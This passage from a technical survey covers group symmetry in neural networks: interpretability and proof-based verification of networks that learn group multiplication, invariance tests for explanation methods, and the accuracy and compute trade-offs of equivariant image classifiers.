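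They also explain how the neurons work together. Write aᵢ for the value of a at point i. Adding up the neurons for all 25 pairs gives

score(z) = constant − Σᵢ ReLU(a_w(i) − aᵢ), with w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹,

where w(i) is the place to which w moves the object in place i. If z = xy, w moves nothing and every term in the sum is 0. Any other w replaces some aᵢ with a larger value, provided that the five values differ, so every wrong answer scores less. With the values in the example, the right answer scores 8 and the best wrong answer 6.

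The score depends on x, y and z only through w. Replacing x with gx and y with yh therefore gives the answer gzh the score that z had before. This makes the network equivariant in each input, and the group acts on the output by reordering the 120 scores. Any network with perfect accuracy has this symmetry in its top answer, because the product of gx and yh is g(xy)h. Wu and colleagues found that the symmetry also holds approximately for all the scores, although the architecture does not enforce it.

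The circuit explains why networks prefer the standard representation. The product of that representation with the sign needs at least ten points instead of five, and so at least 100 neurons instead of 25. The circuit also explains why replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2 and the t/2 terms cancel across the circuit, the replacement roughly doubles the scores.

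Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained on a cyclic group of 53 elements. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. Each intervention still had an effect in the same direction as before, so the original results were weak evidence for the coset algorithm.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

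Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they turned each account into a *verifier*, a program that uses the explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced this method for networks that find the largest of several numbers. The verifier for the new circuit works as follows:

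1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealised network's *margin*, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. By equivariance, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so a single run is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates how much the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce this margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the reduction is smaller than the margin. The real network must answer these correctly.

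Suppose the margin is 2. If no score can differ by more than 0.5 between the two networks, the real margin is at least 1 and the real network's answer must be right. If scores can differ by 1.5, the verifier can't count the pair as correct, even if the real network answers it correctly. A false explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy, but it can't raise it above the real accuracy.

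Running the network on every pair of group elements also gives a proof, by brute force. For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, brute force takes on the order of mn³ steps, while the verifier takes on the order of mn². An explanation is useful in this test if it yields a strong guarantee in less time than brute force.

On 100 networks trained on S5, brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and the verifier took 0.75. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Most of the others got a guarantee of 0%, so the average guarantee was 50.4%, although the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. A verifier based on the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The representation account gave no useful guarantee either, because it doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices.

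Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that didn't fit their account. In some, *a* varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, some of the pairs of points were missing. The neurons in these networks still matched both earlier descriptions, so without the proofs, researchers might not have noticed the mismatch. Such exceptions made up 48% of the networks for S4 and 78% for A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects.

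A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may be too pessimistic. The time saved also doesn't account for the time spent searching for the explanation. They ran the search several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that gradient descent finds irreducible representations for any finite group. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is still an open problem which of these representations a network will learn from a given random start.

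The dispute over cosets continued in an unreviewed first project, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, which found that cosets explained nothing that the representations didn't already explain. But it tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while most coset circuits in S5 use other subgroups.

Other researchers have changed the task. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation account to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some elements have no inverse. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group, where brute force is impossible.

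### What changes with images

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The proofs avoid a weakness of the surrogate theory by Colombini and colleagues, in which the observer decides what counts as complex. Under this test, an explanation must shorten a proof. One that merely restates the network's outputs does not do so, and one that is simple but wrong gives a poor guarantee.

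The method needs a formula for the right answer, and no formula determines which images show a cat. A verifier could use a labelled test set instead, but running the network on that set already gives its accuracy there. The verifier could also try to prove a property that needs no labels, such as invariance to quarter-turns over all possible images.

Symmetry would save much less work in that case. In the group task, suitable choices of g and h turn any pair of inputs into any other, so all 14,400 pairs form a single orbit and one run gives the margin for all of them. An image has at most four versions under quarter-turns, so checking one image covers at most three others.

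Image networks also have many layers, and their learned symmetries are only approximate, as in the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Every mismatch between the real and idealised weights weakens the guarantee, and later layers can amplify the resulting error. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle to short proofs, even for small one-layer transformers.

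## Testing whether explanations respect a classifier's invariance

For image classifiers, where such proofs are hard to obtain, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a weaker test that needs only a known invariance. They argue that if the classifier gives exactly the same output for an image and its shifted copy, a faithful explanation must also treat the two images alike.

Saliency maps should move with the image, but the test also covers two kinds of explanation that should stay the same when the image moves. *Example-importance* methods score training images by their influence on a prediction, and *concept-based* methods report whether the network has detected concepts that a person has chosen, such as "shoe".

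### Two scores

For an explanation method e, an image x and a group G, the *invariance score* and the *equivariance score* are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s( e(gx), e(x) ),
Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s( e(gx), g e(x) ).

The similarity s is cosine similarity for lists of numbers and the share of matching entries for lists of yes-or-no answers. Saliency maps should have an equivariance score of 1, while example and concept explanations should have an invariance score of 1.

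Suppose a classifier is invariant to quarter-turns, and a saliency method marks only the bottom-right pixel of the image (1,2; 3,4), where the 4 is. The table compares the maps the method should produce for rotated copies of the image with the maps it does produce.

| Clockwise turn | Expected map | Actual map | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0,0; 0,1) | (0,0; 0,1) | 1 |
| 90° | (0,0; 1,0) | (0,0; 1,1) | 0.71 |
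| 180° | (1,0; 0,0) | (1,0; 0,0) | 1 |
| 270° | (0,1; 0,0) | (0,0; 0,1) | 0 |

The equivariance score is (1 + 0.71 + 1 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.68.

The average includes the transformation that does nothing, so with four transformations, a map that always marked the bottom-right pixel would still score 0.25. With 100 transformations, the one that does nothing would add only 0.01. The score also depends on whether maps can have negative values. Two unrelated maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, but if the numbers range from −1 to 1, it is about 0. Scores for different groups or different kinds of map are therefore hard to compare.

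### Why gradients turn with the image

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∇f, which lists how fast the output changes with each pixel. Let the matrix P carry out a transformation that leaves f unchanged, so f(Px) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

Pᵀ ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x).

If P is orthogonal, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, and multiplying both sides by P gives

∇f(Px) = P ∇f(x).

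The gradient for the transformed image is therefore the transformed gradient. Quarter-turns and wrap-around shifts only rearrange pixels, so their matrices are orthogonal.

The result can fail if the transformation is not orthogonal. The function x² + 4y² stays the same when (x, y) becomes (−2y, x/2). Its gradient at the point (2, 1) is (4, 8). Applying the transformation to that gradient gives (−16, 2), but the gradient at the transformed point, (−2, 1), is (−4, 8).

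### How a baseline breaks the symmetry

Many attribution methods, as researchers call the methods that produce saliency maps, compare the image with a *baseline*, a reference image that stands for missing information. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x̄ to the image, then multiplies the result pixel by pixel (written ⊙) by the difference between the two:

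e(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this map is equivariant if the transformations leave f and the baseline unchanged and only rearrange pixels. The whole line from the baseline to the image then transforms with the image, and so do the gradients along it. Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee equivariance, because the map includes a pixel-by-pixel product. For example, the rotation that sends (h, v) to (−v, h) is orthogonal but doesn't preserve such products. The product of (1, 2) and (1, 1) is (1, 2), which rotates to (−2, 1), but the product of the rotated pairs, (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), is (2, 1). Crabbé and van der Schaar prove a similar result for methods that replace one pixel at a time with the baseline's pixel and record the change in the output.

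The pixel sum shows how a baseline that changes under rotation can break equivariance. Its gradient is 1 at every pixel, so Integrated Gradients returns x − x̄. With a blank baseline, the map for (1,2; 3,4) is the image itself, so it rotates with the image. With the baseline (4,0; 0,0), the map is (−3,2; 3,4). When the image is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, the map should become (3,−3; 4,2), but Integrated Gradients returns (−1,1; 4,2). The equivariance score over all four turns is 0.61.

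Any image that looks the same after a quarter-turn is a safe baseline for quarter-turns, but only a uniform image is safe for all wrap-around shifts. A baseline computed from the input, such as a blurred copy, also preserves the symmetry if it moves with the input, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

However, the map that failed still correctly explains why this image has a higher pixel sum than the baseline. Its entries add up to 6, the difference between the image's sum (10) and the baseline's (4). Turning only one of the two images changes the comparison, so we shouldn't expect the explanation simply to turn too. The low score is a good reason to question the choice of baseline, but it doesn't show that the method misdescribes the classifier.

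### Influential examples and concepts

Some example-importance methods, including influence functions and TracIn, calculate how the loss on an image responds to small changes in the network's weights, and compare this with the response for each training image. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the resulting scores are invariant, whatever matrices represent the group's action.

The proof requires built-in invariance. It takes derivatives with respect to the weights, so the image and its transformed copy must have the same loss at nearby weights too. A network that has learned to be invariant may meet this condition only at its trained weights.

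Other methods work with the values in a hidden layer. SimplEx describes an image's hidden values as a mixture of those of training images. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) use a linear classifier to detect a concept from the hidden values, and concept activation regions (CARs) allow a curved boundary. These explanations are guaranteed to be invariant only if the hidden layer is. For example, the layer might contain the pair (h, v), and the concept classifier might check whether h is positive. A quarter-turn of the image (1,2; 3,4) then changes h from −2 to 4, so the classifier detects the concept only after the turn.

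### Which methods failed

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 explanation methods, starting with classifiers whose design guarantees invariance. For images, they used FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They added a black border to each picture and applied 100 shifts, combining ten horizontal offsets with ten vertical ones. Their convolutional network treats opposite edges of the image as joined and averages over all positions before its final layers, so these shifts don't affect its output.

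Gradient SHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients, and Feature Permutation, which replaces pixels with those of other images, consistently failed the test. In five FashionMNIST examples, the classifier's output was practically the same after the picture was shifted, but the Gradient SHAP map for the shifted picture had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.21 with the shifted original map. Those examples were chosen to illustrate failure, so the average may be much higher.

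Crabbé and van der Schaar blame these failures on random baselines. This fits Feature Permutation, but according to the appendix, every method that needed a baseline used a blank one. Gradient SHAP also evaluates the gradient at random points between the baseline and the image. With a blank baseline and enough random points, its result approaches that of Integrated Gradients, which is equivariant. The low similarities may therefore be mostly sampling noise. Running Gradient SHAP twice on the same unshifted image would show how much of the difference is noise, but they don't report this comparison.

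The same pattern appeared outside images, with heartbeat recordings shifted in time, molecules with renumbered atoms, and 3D objects represented by 1,000 points in any order. For the 3D objects, only five methods scored clearly below 1. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation did so, and the three hidden-layer methods, SimplEx, CAVs and CARs, did so when applied to an equivariant layer but not when applied to an invariant one.

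The scores overlap only partly with *sensitivity*, an older robustness measure of how much an explanation can change when the input changes very slightly. Across heartbeat recordings, the correlation between sensitivity and equivariance ranged from −0.62 for Integrated Gradients to −0.23 for a method that blanks out one value at a time.

### Nearly invariant classifiers

For photographs, Crabbé and van der Schaar used Weiler and Cesa's steerable networks. The design favours invariance to rotations and reflections, but training can break that invariance. They took a network trained on one set of photographs, STL-10, and tested it on another, CINIC-10, with the eight combinations of quarter-turns and reflections. The average equivariance score was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. The loss-based methods still scored 0.99 for invariance.

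Integrated Gradients had a blank baseline here as well, so the baseline can't explain its lower score. During training, the network's output stayed almost invariant while its gradient lost much of its equivariance. The same happened in convolutional networks without the final averaging over positions. Training on shifted copies made their output almost invariant, but their saliency maps still didn't shift properly with the input.

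Two outputs can be nearly equal while their slopes differ greatly. Suppose a network computes the pixel sum plus 0.01 sin(1000a), where a is the top-left pixel. Rotating the image by 90 degrees changes the output by at most 0.02. But the output's slope with respect to the top-left pixel is 1 + 10 cos(1000a), which can be anything from −9 to 11, while its slope with respect to every other pixel is 1. The gradient can therefore differ sharply at the top-left pixel however the image is turned.

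In their appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar write that they expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high score. The example contradicts this. The gradient describes the network's slopes exactly, but it gets a low score because those slopes lack the symmetry. The test is therefore reliable only if the classifier is exactly invariant.

Their advice to users comes down to five guidelines:

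1. Use saliency methods with a baseline that the group leaves unchanged.
2. To find influential training examples, use loss-based methods, or apply methods based on hidden values only to invariant layers.
3. Train concept classifiers on invariant layers.
4. If a method still isn't invariant enough, average its explanations over more and more transformations until it is, provided that the classifier itself is invariant.
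5. Don't assume that a method that passes on an invariant classifier will also pass on a nearly invariant one.

### Averaging explanations over the group

The fourth guideline applies the group average to explanations instead of predictions. For a concept classifier, this average is the share of transformed copies in which the classifier detects the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged concept explanations for heartbeats and clothing images over increasing numbers of shifts. The invariance score rose steadily and reached 1 when they used all the shifts. CARs needed fewer shifts than CAVs. Crabbé and van der Schaar still prefer methods that are invariant by design, and they describe the average as an explanation for the whole orbit rather than a repaired explanation for one image.

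A saliency map needs a different average, because its parts have to stay with the parts of the image. Each map has to be turned back first:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ e(gx).

For the four maps in the table, this gives (0,¼; ¼,¾), which turns exactly with the image. Averaging the maps without turning them back gives (¼,0; ¼,¾) for all four images, so the result doesn't turn with the image.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of this kind for vision transformers, whose saliency maps often show a grid that matches the patches into which the network cuts the image. A vision transformer multiplies its input by matrices that depend on that input, such as attention weights. DAVE treats these matrices as fixed for the given image and combines them into one set of pixel weights. It does this for 50 noisy copies of the image, rotated by up to 20° and slightly shifted, then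 turns the results back and averages them.

In one test of whether the maps find the right object, DAVE scored 65.8% on the DeiT-III transformer, compared with 53.8% for the best other method. On an older transformer, DAVE led by only 1.8 percentage points, and another method placed more of its map's total weight inside the object's bounding box. Wróbel and colleagues don't report an equivariance score. Rotations of up to 20° don't form a group, so averaging over them doesn't guarantee an exactly equivariant map.

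The larger problem is that ordinary vision transformers aren't exactly invariant, even to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* showed this in tests of a small one. If patch boundaries affect the output, a grid in the saliency map may be partly accurate. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but consider them uninformative about individual predictions. Their average may well make the map easier to read, but it does so by removing an asymmetry that the network has.

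### Training a model to explain itself

*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (Wang and Wang, 2021) introduces SITE, a classifier trained to produce explanations that move with the image, rather than having them repaired afterwards. One part of SITE converts the image into a grid of features z. A second part, the generator, uses z to produce a *prototype* wᵢ of the same size for each class i. The score for class i is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of z and wᵢ, and these products are the explanation. If z is (2, 1) and the prototype for "cat" is (3, 1), the products are 6 and 1, and the score for "cat" is 7.

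During training, SITE sees randomly rotated and shifted images. The loss penalises wrong labels and also compares each prototype, after undoing the transformation, with the features of an untransformed training image from the same class. This encourages equivariant explanations but doesn't guarantee them.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SITE classified 89.2% of untransformed test images correctly. An ordinary network with the same feature extractor, also trained on transformed images, reached 86.2%, so the built-in explanation didn't reduce accuracy.

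Wang and Wang scored explanations by *self-consistency*, the average cosine similarity between the transformed map of the original image and the map of the transformed image. The score leaves out the empty corners that rotation creates. Crabbé and van der Schaar's equivariance score generalises it.

| Explanation of SITE | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| SITE's own | 0.886 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.882 |
| DeConvNet | 0.859 |
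| Gradient | 0.717 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.116 |

SITE's own explanation is only 0.004 ahead of Grad-CAM, a standard method designed for ordinary networks, and Wang and Wang give no error bars. Both methods calculate a map on a coarse grid and stretch it smoothly over the image. Smooth maps still overlap well when they are misaligned by a few pixels, but detailed gradient maps don't, so the ranking may partly reflect the maps' resolution.

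Wang and Wang also call SITE's explanations faithful because the contributions add up to the class score. The contributions do add up, but the prototypes come from a generator that is itself an unexplained neural network. The generator could recognise the cat on its own and then output a "cat" prototype that matches z well. The explanation would then show where the prototype and the features agree, but not why the generator produced that prototype.

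### Consistent maps and consistent evidence

A model trained to produce consistent maps may also learn to make the maps match without using the same evidence in an image and its transformed copy. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, try to avoid this by searching for evidence directly. Their search repeatedly adds the image region that best supports the prediction, until the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then train the classifier so that the same search on a flipped image would choose the mirrored regions in the same order.

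The test used a vision transformer and 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The *stability* of an explanation measures how well the regions chosen before an image is flipped overlap those chosen after, with a penalty for large regions.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.14 |
| Consistent gradient-based maps (GC) | 91.9% | 0.14 |
| Consistent gradient-based maps (CGC) | 92.6% | 0.13 |
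| Consistent search | 93.3% | 0.27 |

The two methods that train for consistent gradient-based maps didn't improve stability, which supports the suspicion that a network can have consistent maps without consistent evidence. The new method's higher figure is weaker evidence because the stability test appears to use the same kind of search as the training, so the network was trained for something close to the test. On the full ImageNet set, the training also shrank the selected regions from 55% of the image to 31%, which reduces the penalty. Jiao and colleagues found that average accuracy on transformed images rose by only 0.55 percentage points for one convolutional network and 0.33 for another. Their preprint still contains drafting notes, including one asking for missing quantitative support, so the results need independent confirmation.

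### What a perfect score can hide

An equivariance score of 1 doesn't show that an explanation reflects what the classifier has learned. For quarter-turns and wrap-around shifts, a method scores 1 if it gives every pixel of every image the same importance, or if it ignores the classifier and returns the image itself or a drawing of its edges as the saliency map. In a network with built-in invariance, gradients are equivariant even before training, because the proof of their equivariance holds for any weights.

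Other tests catch some of these cases. Researchers can replace the network's weights with random ones and check that the map changes. A map that only traces the image's edges would stay the same. They can also delete the highest-scoring pixels and check that the classifier's confidence falls faster than when they delete other pixels. A uniform map fails this test because it doesn't rank the pixels.

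A low score is also weaker evidence against an explanation of the network's internal steps. The earlier network that computes the pixel sum from two row sums has an invariant output, but its row sums change when the image is rotated, so an explanation that lists them must change too. An invariant output therefore constrains explanations meant to be behaviourally faithful, but not necessarily those meant to be explanatorily faithful.

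## When a built-in symmetry helps or harms image classification

An exactly invariant classifier is easier to explain than an ordinary one, but few users would give up much accuracy for that. Whether they would need to depends on the images, the size of the training set, and what is held equal when comparing networks, since two networks with the same number of weights can differ severalfold in the computation they need.

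### Early comparisons at equal size

Cohen and Welling trained networks on 10,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.0% of the test digits, while a p4 network with about as many weights misclassified 2.3%. A third network, which pooled over the four orientations after every layer instead of only at the end, misclassified 3.2%.

Building symmetry under quarter-turns and reflections into a 44-layer network cut its error on CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 6.5%, even though objects in those photographs usually stand upright. When both versions were trained on flipped and slightly shifted copies, the error was 5.6% for the ordinary network and 4.9% for the symmetric one, so simple augmentation removed most of the advantage. The remaining advantage probably comes from small patterns such as edges, which occur in all orientations even in upright photographs.

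These networks had the same number of weights but needed different amounts of computation. The p4 version has twice as many feature maps as the ordinary network. A layer's computation grows with the number of input maps times the number of output maps, so the p4 version needs about four times as many multiplications. Adding reflections raises the factor to eight. An ordinary network with that much extra computation might also have improved.

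Weiler and Cesa compared 57 network designs with similar numbers of weights on three versions of MNIST, each with 12,000 training digits. For each version, they also trained every network on copies of the digits, transformed in the same ways as that version's digits. The table gives percentage error rates for five designs.

| Built-in invariance | Upright digits | Rotated | Rotated and mirrored |
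|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 2.87 | 5.53 |
| 4 rotations | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.40 |
| 16 rotations | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.93 |
| 4 rotations, with reflections | 1.69 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| 16 rotations, with reflections | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.62 |

A network has a much lower error when its built-in symmetry matches the data, and with so few training digits, augmentation doesn't fully make up for the lack of that symmetry. But full invariance to rotations and reflections nearly doubles the error on upright digits.

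### Mirror and eightfold symmetry on ImageNet

Until recently, the main objection to using equivariant networks on large data sets was the extra computation. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) removed this objection for mirror symmetry by reducing the computation in their layers. Half of the features in their networks stay the same when the image is mirrored, and the other half change sign. In the 2×2 image, for example, the pixel sum and v stay the same, while h and the diagonal difference change sign. By Schur's lemma, an equivariant linear layer can't connect the two types, so half of its weights are zero. Earlier software multiplied by these zeros anyway, but theirs skips them, which halves the number of multiplications.

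In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the eight combinations of quarter-turns and reflections. An equivariant linear layer has an eighth of the weights and needs 5.33 times fewer multiplications. They used these layers in the first half of each vision transformer. One version then makes the features invariant, so the label can't depend on the image's orientation. The other, a *hybrid*, continues with ordinary layers, which can use the orientation.

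Both teams trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the two largest sizes. Computation is in billions of operations per image, and the last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the test photographs are randomly rotated.

| Transformer | Weights (millions) | Cost | Accuracy | Effect of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, ordinary | 632 | 168 | 84.6% | −12.6 |
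| ViT-H, mirror-invariant | 316 | 87 | 84.4% | – |
| ViT-H, eightfold invariant | 362 | 104 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| ViT-H, eightfold hybrid | 356 | 102 | 85.0% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 304 | 62 | 84.2% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, mirror-invariant | 152 | 32 | 83.4% | – |
| ViT-L, eightfold invariant | 176 | 39 | 84.0% | 0.0 |
| ViT-L, eightfold hybrid | 171 | 38 | 84.5% | −13.6 |

The symmetric models nearly match the accuracy of ordinary ones that use much more compute, but a smaller ordinary model also uses less. For a rough comparison at equal compute, we can interpolate between the ordinary models, including the smaller ViT-B (18 billion operations, 83.1%), on a logarithmic scale of compute. An ordinary transformer would then reach about 84.3% with the compute of the mirror-invariant ViT-H, and about 83.6% with that of the mirror-invariant ViT-L. Mirror symmetry therefore makes almost no difference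 at equal compute. The eightfold invariant models score 0.2 to 0.3 points above the interpolated values, and the hybrids score 0.6 to 0.7 points above them.

Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Bökman and colleagues trained each model only once, and both teams took the accuracies of the ordinary transformers from earlier publications. Neither team tuned the training procedure for the symmetric models, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Small mirror-invariant models did much worse. The accuracy of a small perceptron-based network fell from 79.4% to 74.9%, and the smallest mirror-invariant transformer never trained successfully. Bökman and colleagues suspect that the standard training procedure is too restrictive for a model with half the weights.

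The time savings are also smaller than the savings in operations. The mirror-invariant ViT-H needs about half the operations of the ordinary one but processes only 16% more images per second. Graphics processors handle a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones, so wider networks gain more. For networks with equivariant layers throughout, Nordström and colleagues measured speeds from 1.3 times that of the ordinary version for ViT-L to 3.5 times for a 22-billion-parameter design, which they did not train.

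One experiment separates the effect of the symmetry from that of the zeros in the weight matrices. A smaller hybrid had an unconstrained first layer but kept the zeros everywhere else. It could still have learned to be equivariant, but its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 83.0% when the first layer was constrained. This suggests that the symmetry does more than reduce computation.

Work from 2026 mostly extends these designs and does less to establish their value. *REViT-v2* brings an earlier rotation- and reflection-equivariant transformer to ImageNet by restricting self-attention to local windows. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, report consistent gains in accuracy and data efficiency across a range of vision tasks. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, cover any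 finite group of rotations and reflections, including sixfold rotations on hexagonal patches. They tested their models using small training sets of aerial photographs, which have no natural upright position, and call the gains at equal numbers of weights preliminary.

### Does symmetry still matter with enough data and compute?

The case against building in symmetry is that a plain network can learn it. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that in the long run, methods that use more computation beat those that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Prominent recent models that predict the shapes of proteins and small molecules offer some support, since they use plain architectures with data augmentation even though rotation is an exact symmetry of both problems. For images, Bökman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Klee and colleagues in which rotation-invariant networks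 usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of weights on ImageNet but took far longer to train.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the question systematically, though not on images. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one over training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Each network received the positions of several rigid objects at two moments and predicted their positions at the next, after gravity and collisions had acted. This task is exactly equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections of space.

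With practically unlimited data, the lowest loss each type could reach with a budget of C operations was approximately

L_ordinary = 1.03 / C^0.268, L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. By these formulas, the ratio of ordinary to equivariant loss shrinks from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio may be constant. An ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss, so the equivariant model's advantage is large when measured in operations. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant code also used the hardware less efficiently, so the advantage could be much smaller in hours of training.

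A second experiment varied the amount of data while holding compute fixed. With little data, the ordinary transformer did far worse than the equivariant one, but augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. When the networks saw every example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer remained better. So augmentation can replace a built-in symmetry when data are scarce and training is long, but in this task it didn't remove the equivariant transformer's advantage at equal compute.

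Bökman and colleagues argue that if a network learns equivariance anyway, a designer may as well build it in and save computation. The argument is convincing for mirror symmetry, since Lenc and Vedaldi found that almost all of AlexNet's late channels were invariant to it. It is weaker for quarter-turns, to which fewer than a quarter of those channels were invariant. Bökman and colleagues also acknowledge that their equal split between features that mirroring leaves unchanged and features whose sign it flips may not be best, since ordinary classifiers often learn more of the unchanged kind.

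Nordström and colleagues didn't train an ordinary transformer on rotated images, so their ImageNet results can't show whether augmentation or built-in rotational symmetry works better. We don't know how much of the 12.6-point loss augmentation would have recovered, or how much it would have reduced accuracy on upright photographs.

### The error that a wrong symmetry forces

If the correct label changes under a transformation, no amount of data or compute can rescue a classifier that is invariant to it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases for an image x and a transformation g:

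- The symmetry is *correct* if gx also occurs in the data and its label changes as the model's symmetry requires. For an invariant classifier, that means the same label, as with a 0 turned upside down.
- It is *incorrect* if gx occurs in the data with a different label, as with a 6 that becomes a 9.
- It is *extrinsic* if gx doesn't occur in the data at all, as with an upside-down 4.

A lower bound on the error follows from the incorrect cases. An invariant classifier gives a single label c to all the images in an orbit O. Let P(O) be the probability that a random image comes from O, and P(O, c) the probability that it comes from O and has the correct label c. The classifier is wrong on every image in O with another label, which happens with probability P(O) − P(O, c). The best choice of c is the most probable label in the orbit. Adding up the orbits gives

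error ≥ Σ_O [P(O) − max_c P(O, c)].

This bound comes from the same kind of count as the bound for surrogates, but it uses the correct labels instead of the labels the classifier predicts. A classifier that can represent every invariant function can reach this bound exactly.

Suppose a data set contains the ten digits in equal numbers, and every 9 is an upside-down 6, with each drawing of a 6 exactly as common as the 9 it turns into. Each 6 is in the same orbit as its 9 under half-turns, so a classifier invariant to half-turns gives both the same label and must get one wrong. The 6s and 9s make up 20% of the images, so the error is at least 10%. The total error is the same whether the classifier labels all of these images 6 or labels some pairs 6 and others 9.

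The bound depends on the matching frequencies. Suppose 80% of the 6s have a curved stem and 20% a straight one, while 20% of the 9s are half-turned curved 6s and 80% are half-turned straight 6s. If the classifier labels the curved drawings 6 and the straight ones 9, it is wrong on 20% of each digit, and the bound falls to 4%.

Wang and colleagues tested the example on printed digits with a network invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. They expected an accuracy of at most 90%, but the network reached 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. The 90% bound follows from a theorem, so one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. They suspect that in some fonts an upside-down 9 looks different from a 6, so the two digits don't share an orbit.

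In the same comparison on handwritten digits, the invariant network was less accurate than the ordinary network by 1.4 to 6.8 percentage points on 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and within one point of it on 0, 1, 3 and 8. The known symmetry can explain this pattern, because each of the six affected digits resembles another of the six when rotated, flipped or both. A rotated 6 becomes a 9, a flipped 2 resembles a 5, and a 4 that is both turned by 90° and flipped resembles a 7.

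Weiler and Cesa's results on upright digits fit this account. With group convolution, they tested nine finite groups that include reflections. The four without quarter-turns had errors between 0.94% and 1.05%, while the five with quarter-turns had errors between 1.64% and 1.69%. Quarter-turns without reflections did little harm, as the first table shows. The error jumps only for groups with both, which can turn a 4 into something like a 7. In this case, we can predict which mistakes a classifier will make from its symmetry group, without inspecting its weights.

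### When the transformed images never occur

For extrinsic symmetries, the bound is zero because each orbit contains only one image from the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggested that such symmetries may help a network learn, but Wang and colleagues later showed that they can also do harm.

A version of their counterexample has four data points: (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) in class A, and (0,1,−1) and (1,0,−1) in class B. A linear classifier can separate the classes by the sign of the third number. If it must be invariant to changing that sign, it can use only the first two numbers. Each class then occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. The invariant classifier gets at most three of the four points right, although no orbit contains conflicting labels. The invariance makes the task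 harder, though a more flexible classifier could still solve it.

They found the same effect in a simulated robot that had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. An ordinary network succeeded in 99.5% of trials, while one with built-in mirror symmetry succeeded in 71.5%, because it had to learn the shades to tell left from right.

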